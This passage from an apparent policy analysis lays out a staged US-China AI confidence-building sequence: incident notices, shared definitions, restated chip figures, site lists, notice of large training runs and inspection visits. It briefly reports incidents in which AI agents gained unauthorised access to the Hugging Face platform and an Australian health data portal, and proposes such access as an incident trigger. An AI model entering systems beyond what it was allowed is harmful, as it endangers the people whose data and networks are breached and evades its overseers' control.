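| 3. Public figures restated officially | A ministry has to answer for the number | The figures prompt tighter export controls | Large revisions without an explanation | Two reports in a row fit the outside evidence |
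| 4. Site lists | Analysts can look for what is missing | The list helps an attacker choose targets | Satellites find a large unlisted site and its government won't explain it | Both sides have explained the main discrepancies |
| 5. Notice of large runs | A rival has time to ask questions or prepare | A close rival rushes its own model | A large model appears without notice | Several runs start and end roughly as announced |
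| 6. Visits | Inspectors can see whether the declared chips exist | Spying | The host delays or keeps moving the limits of the visit | Visitors may choose the sites and chips themselves |

**Incident notices** could begin soonest because both governments have already agreed to the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold and probably appoint technical staff. He suggested one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

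A notice might give the time of the incident, the networks the agent entered, whether it is still active and whom to call. It wouldn't need to include the model's weights or the full logs. The two sides should also send practice alerts every month to check that warnings reach the people who need them. Sisson says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The two militaries already have a working group on crisis communication, which could help to arrange this. The group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

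After a year, each side could estimate how honest the other's notices were. If A had independently traced ten serious accidents to B's agents, and B had already reported eight of them, B's reporting rate would be about 80% for the accidents A can detect. The rate for the rest might be lower, because B has more reason to report what it expects A to discover. The US may be tested first, because the recent incidents that VOA describes, an intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face and a breach of an Australian health data portal, both involved agents built with OpenAI's models.

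**Shared definitions** matter because the governments don't even use the same name for the subject. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry was still calling it AI three days after the summit.

Officials from both countries could test their definitions on an invented inventory. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips running at home, 30,000 in storage and 60,000 that its companies rent abroad. Its total could be 100,000, 130,000, 160,000 or 190,000, depending on what the rules include. If the two sides calculate different totals from the same inventory, their real declarations won't be comparable. Neither side has to reveal anything about its own chips to take part.

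**Restated public figures** would bring export controls into the exchange for the first time. China could begin with the quarterly total it already publishes, adding which chips it counts and at what speed. The US would have to collect figures from its companies before it could publish an equivalent. The two sides should agree on how each may use the data, or on older chips, before China has to include smuggled or rented chips. Otherwise China could restate a total that leaves those chips out, and Beijing would then have to defend, as its official position, an error that everyone had suspected.

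The two governments could start their site lists with data centres that satellite images and news reports have already revealed. Disclosing the chip generations at each site would show where restricted chips may be, so the governments could add that information after settling the terms on older chips.

The lists would also be the first serious test of each side's intentions. By the logic of Kydd's model, the earlier steps are too small to reveal those intentions, because a government planning to cheat could send honest incident notices and attend meetings about definitions for years. The US and China should therefore treat success in the first three steps only as evidence that their officials can run an exchange, and should keep watching each other just as closely.

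**Notice of large runs** should wait until the governments have agreed on a minimum standard of safety testing, because the two sides may be nearly level. Officials could use the proposals from Bessent and Abiri to prepare for this if they begin comparing testing practices alongside the incident channel. American and Chinese developers would also have to accept that a foreign government would learn of their largest runs before their customers did.

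Visits should come last because they expose the most. A first visit, to a site that the host chooses, would mainly let both sides practice handling phones, escorts and company secrets. Random sampling, which can test the whole list, would come later.

The length of the sequence is uncertain, but it would almost certainly take at least two years, because step 3 requires two quarterly reports and step 5 requires several large training runs. The figures would become less useful during that time as algorithms improve. Governments that expect a dangerous leap in AI sooner might start exchanging site lists and notices of training runs immediately and accept more disputes over definitions.

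If one step fails, the next should not go ahead, but the incident channel should stay open because it would be most useful when relations are bad. Its link with the trade talks is therefore a weakness, since a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could interrupt the AI dialogue too. The trade truce is due to end on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Without disclosing any chips, they could protect the channel by giving it its own staff and a written rule that both sides will keep it open during any dispute.
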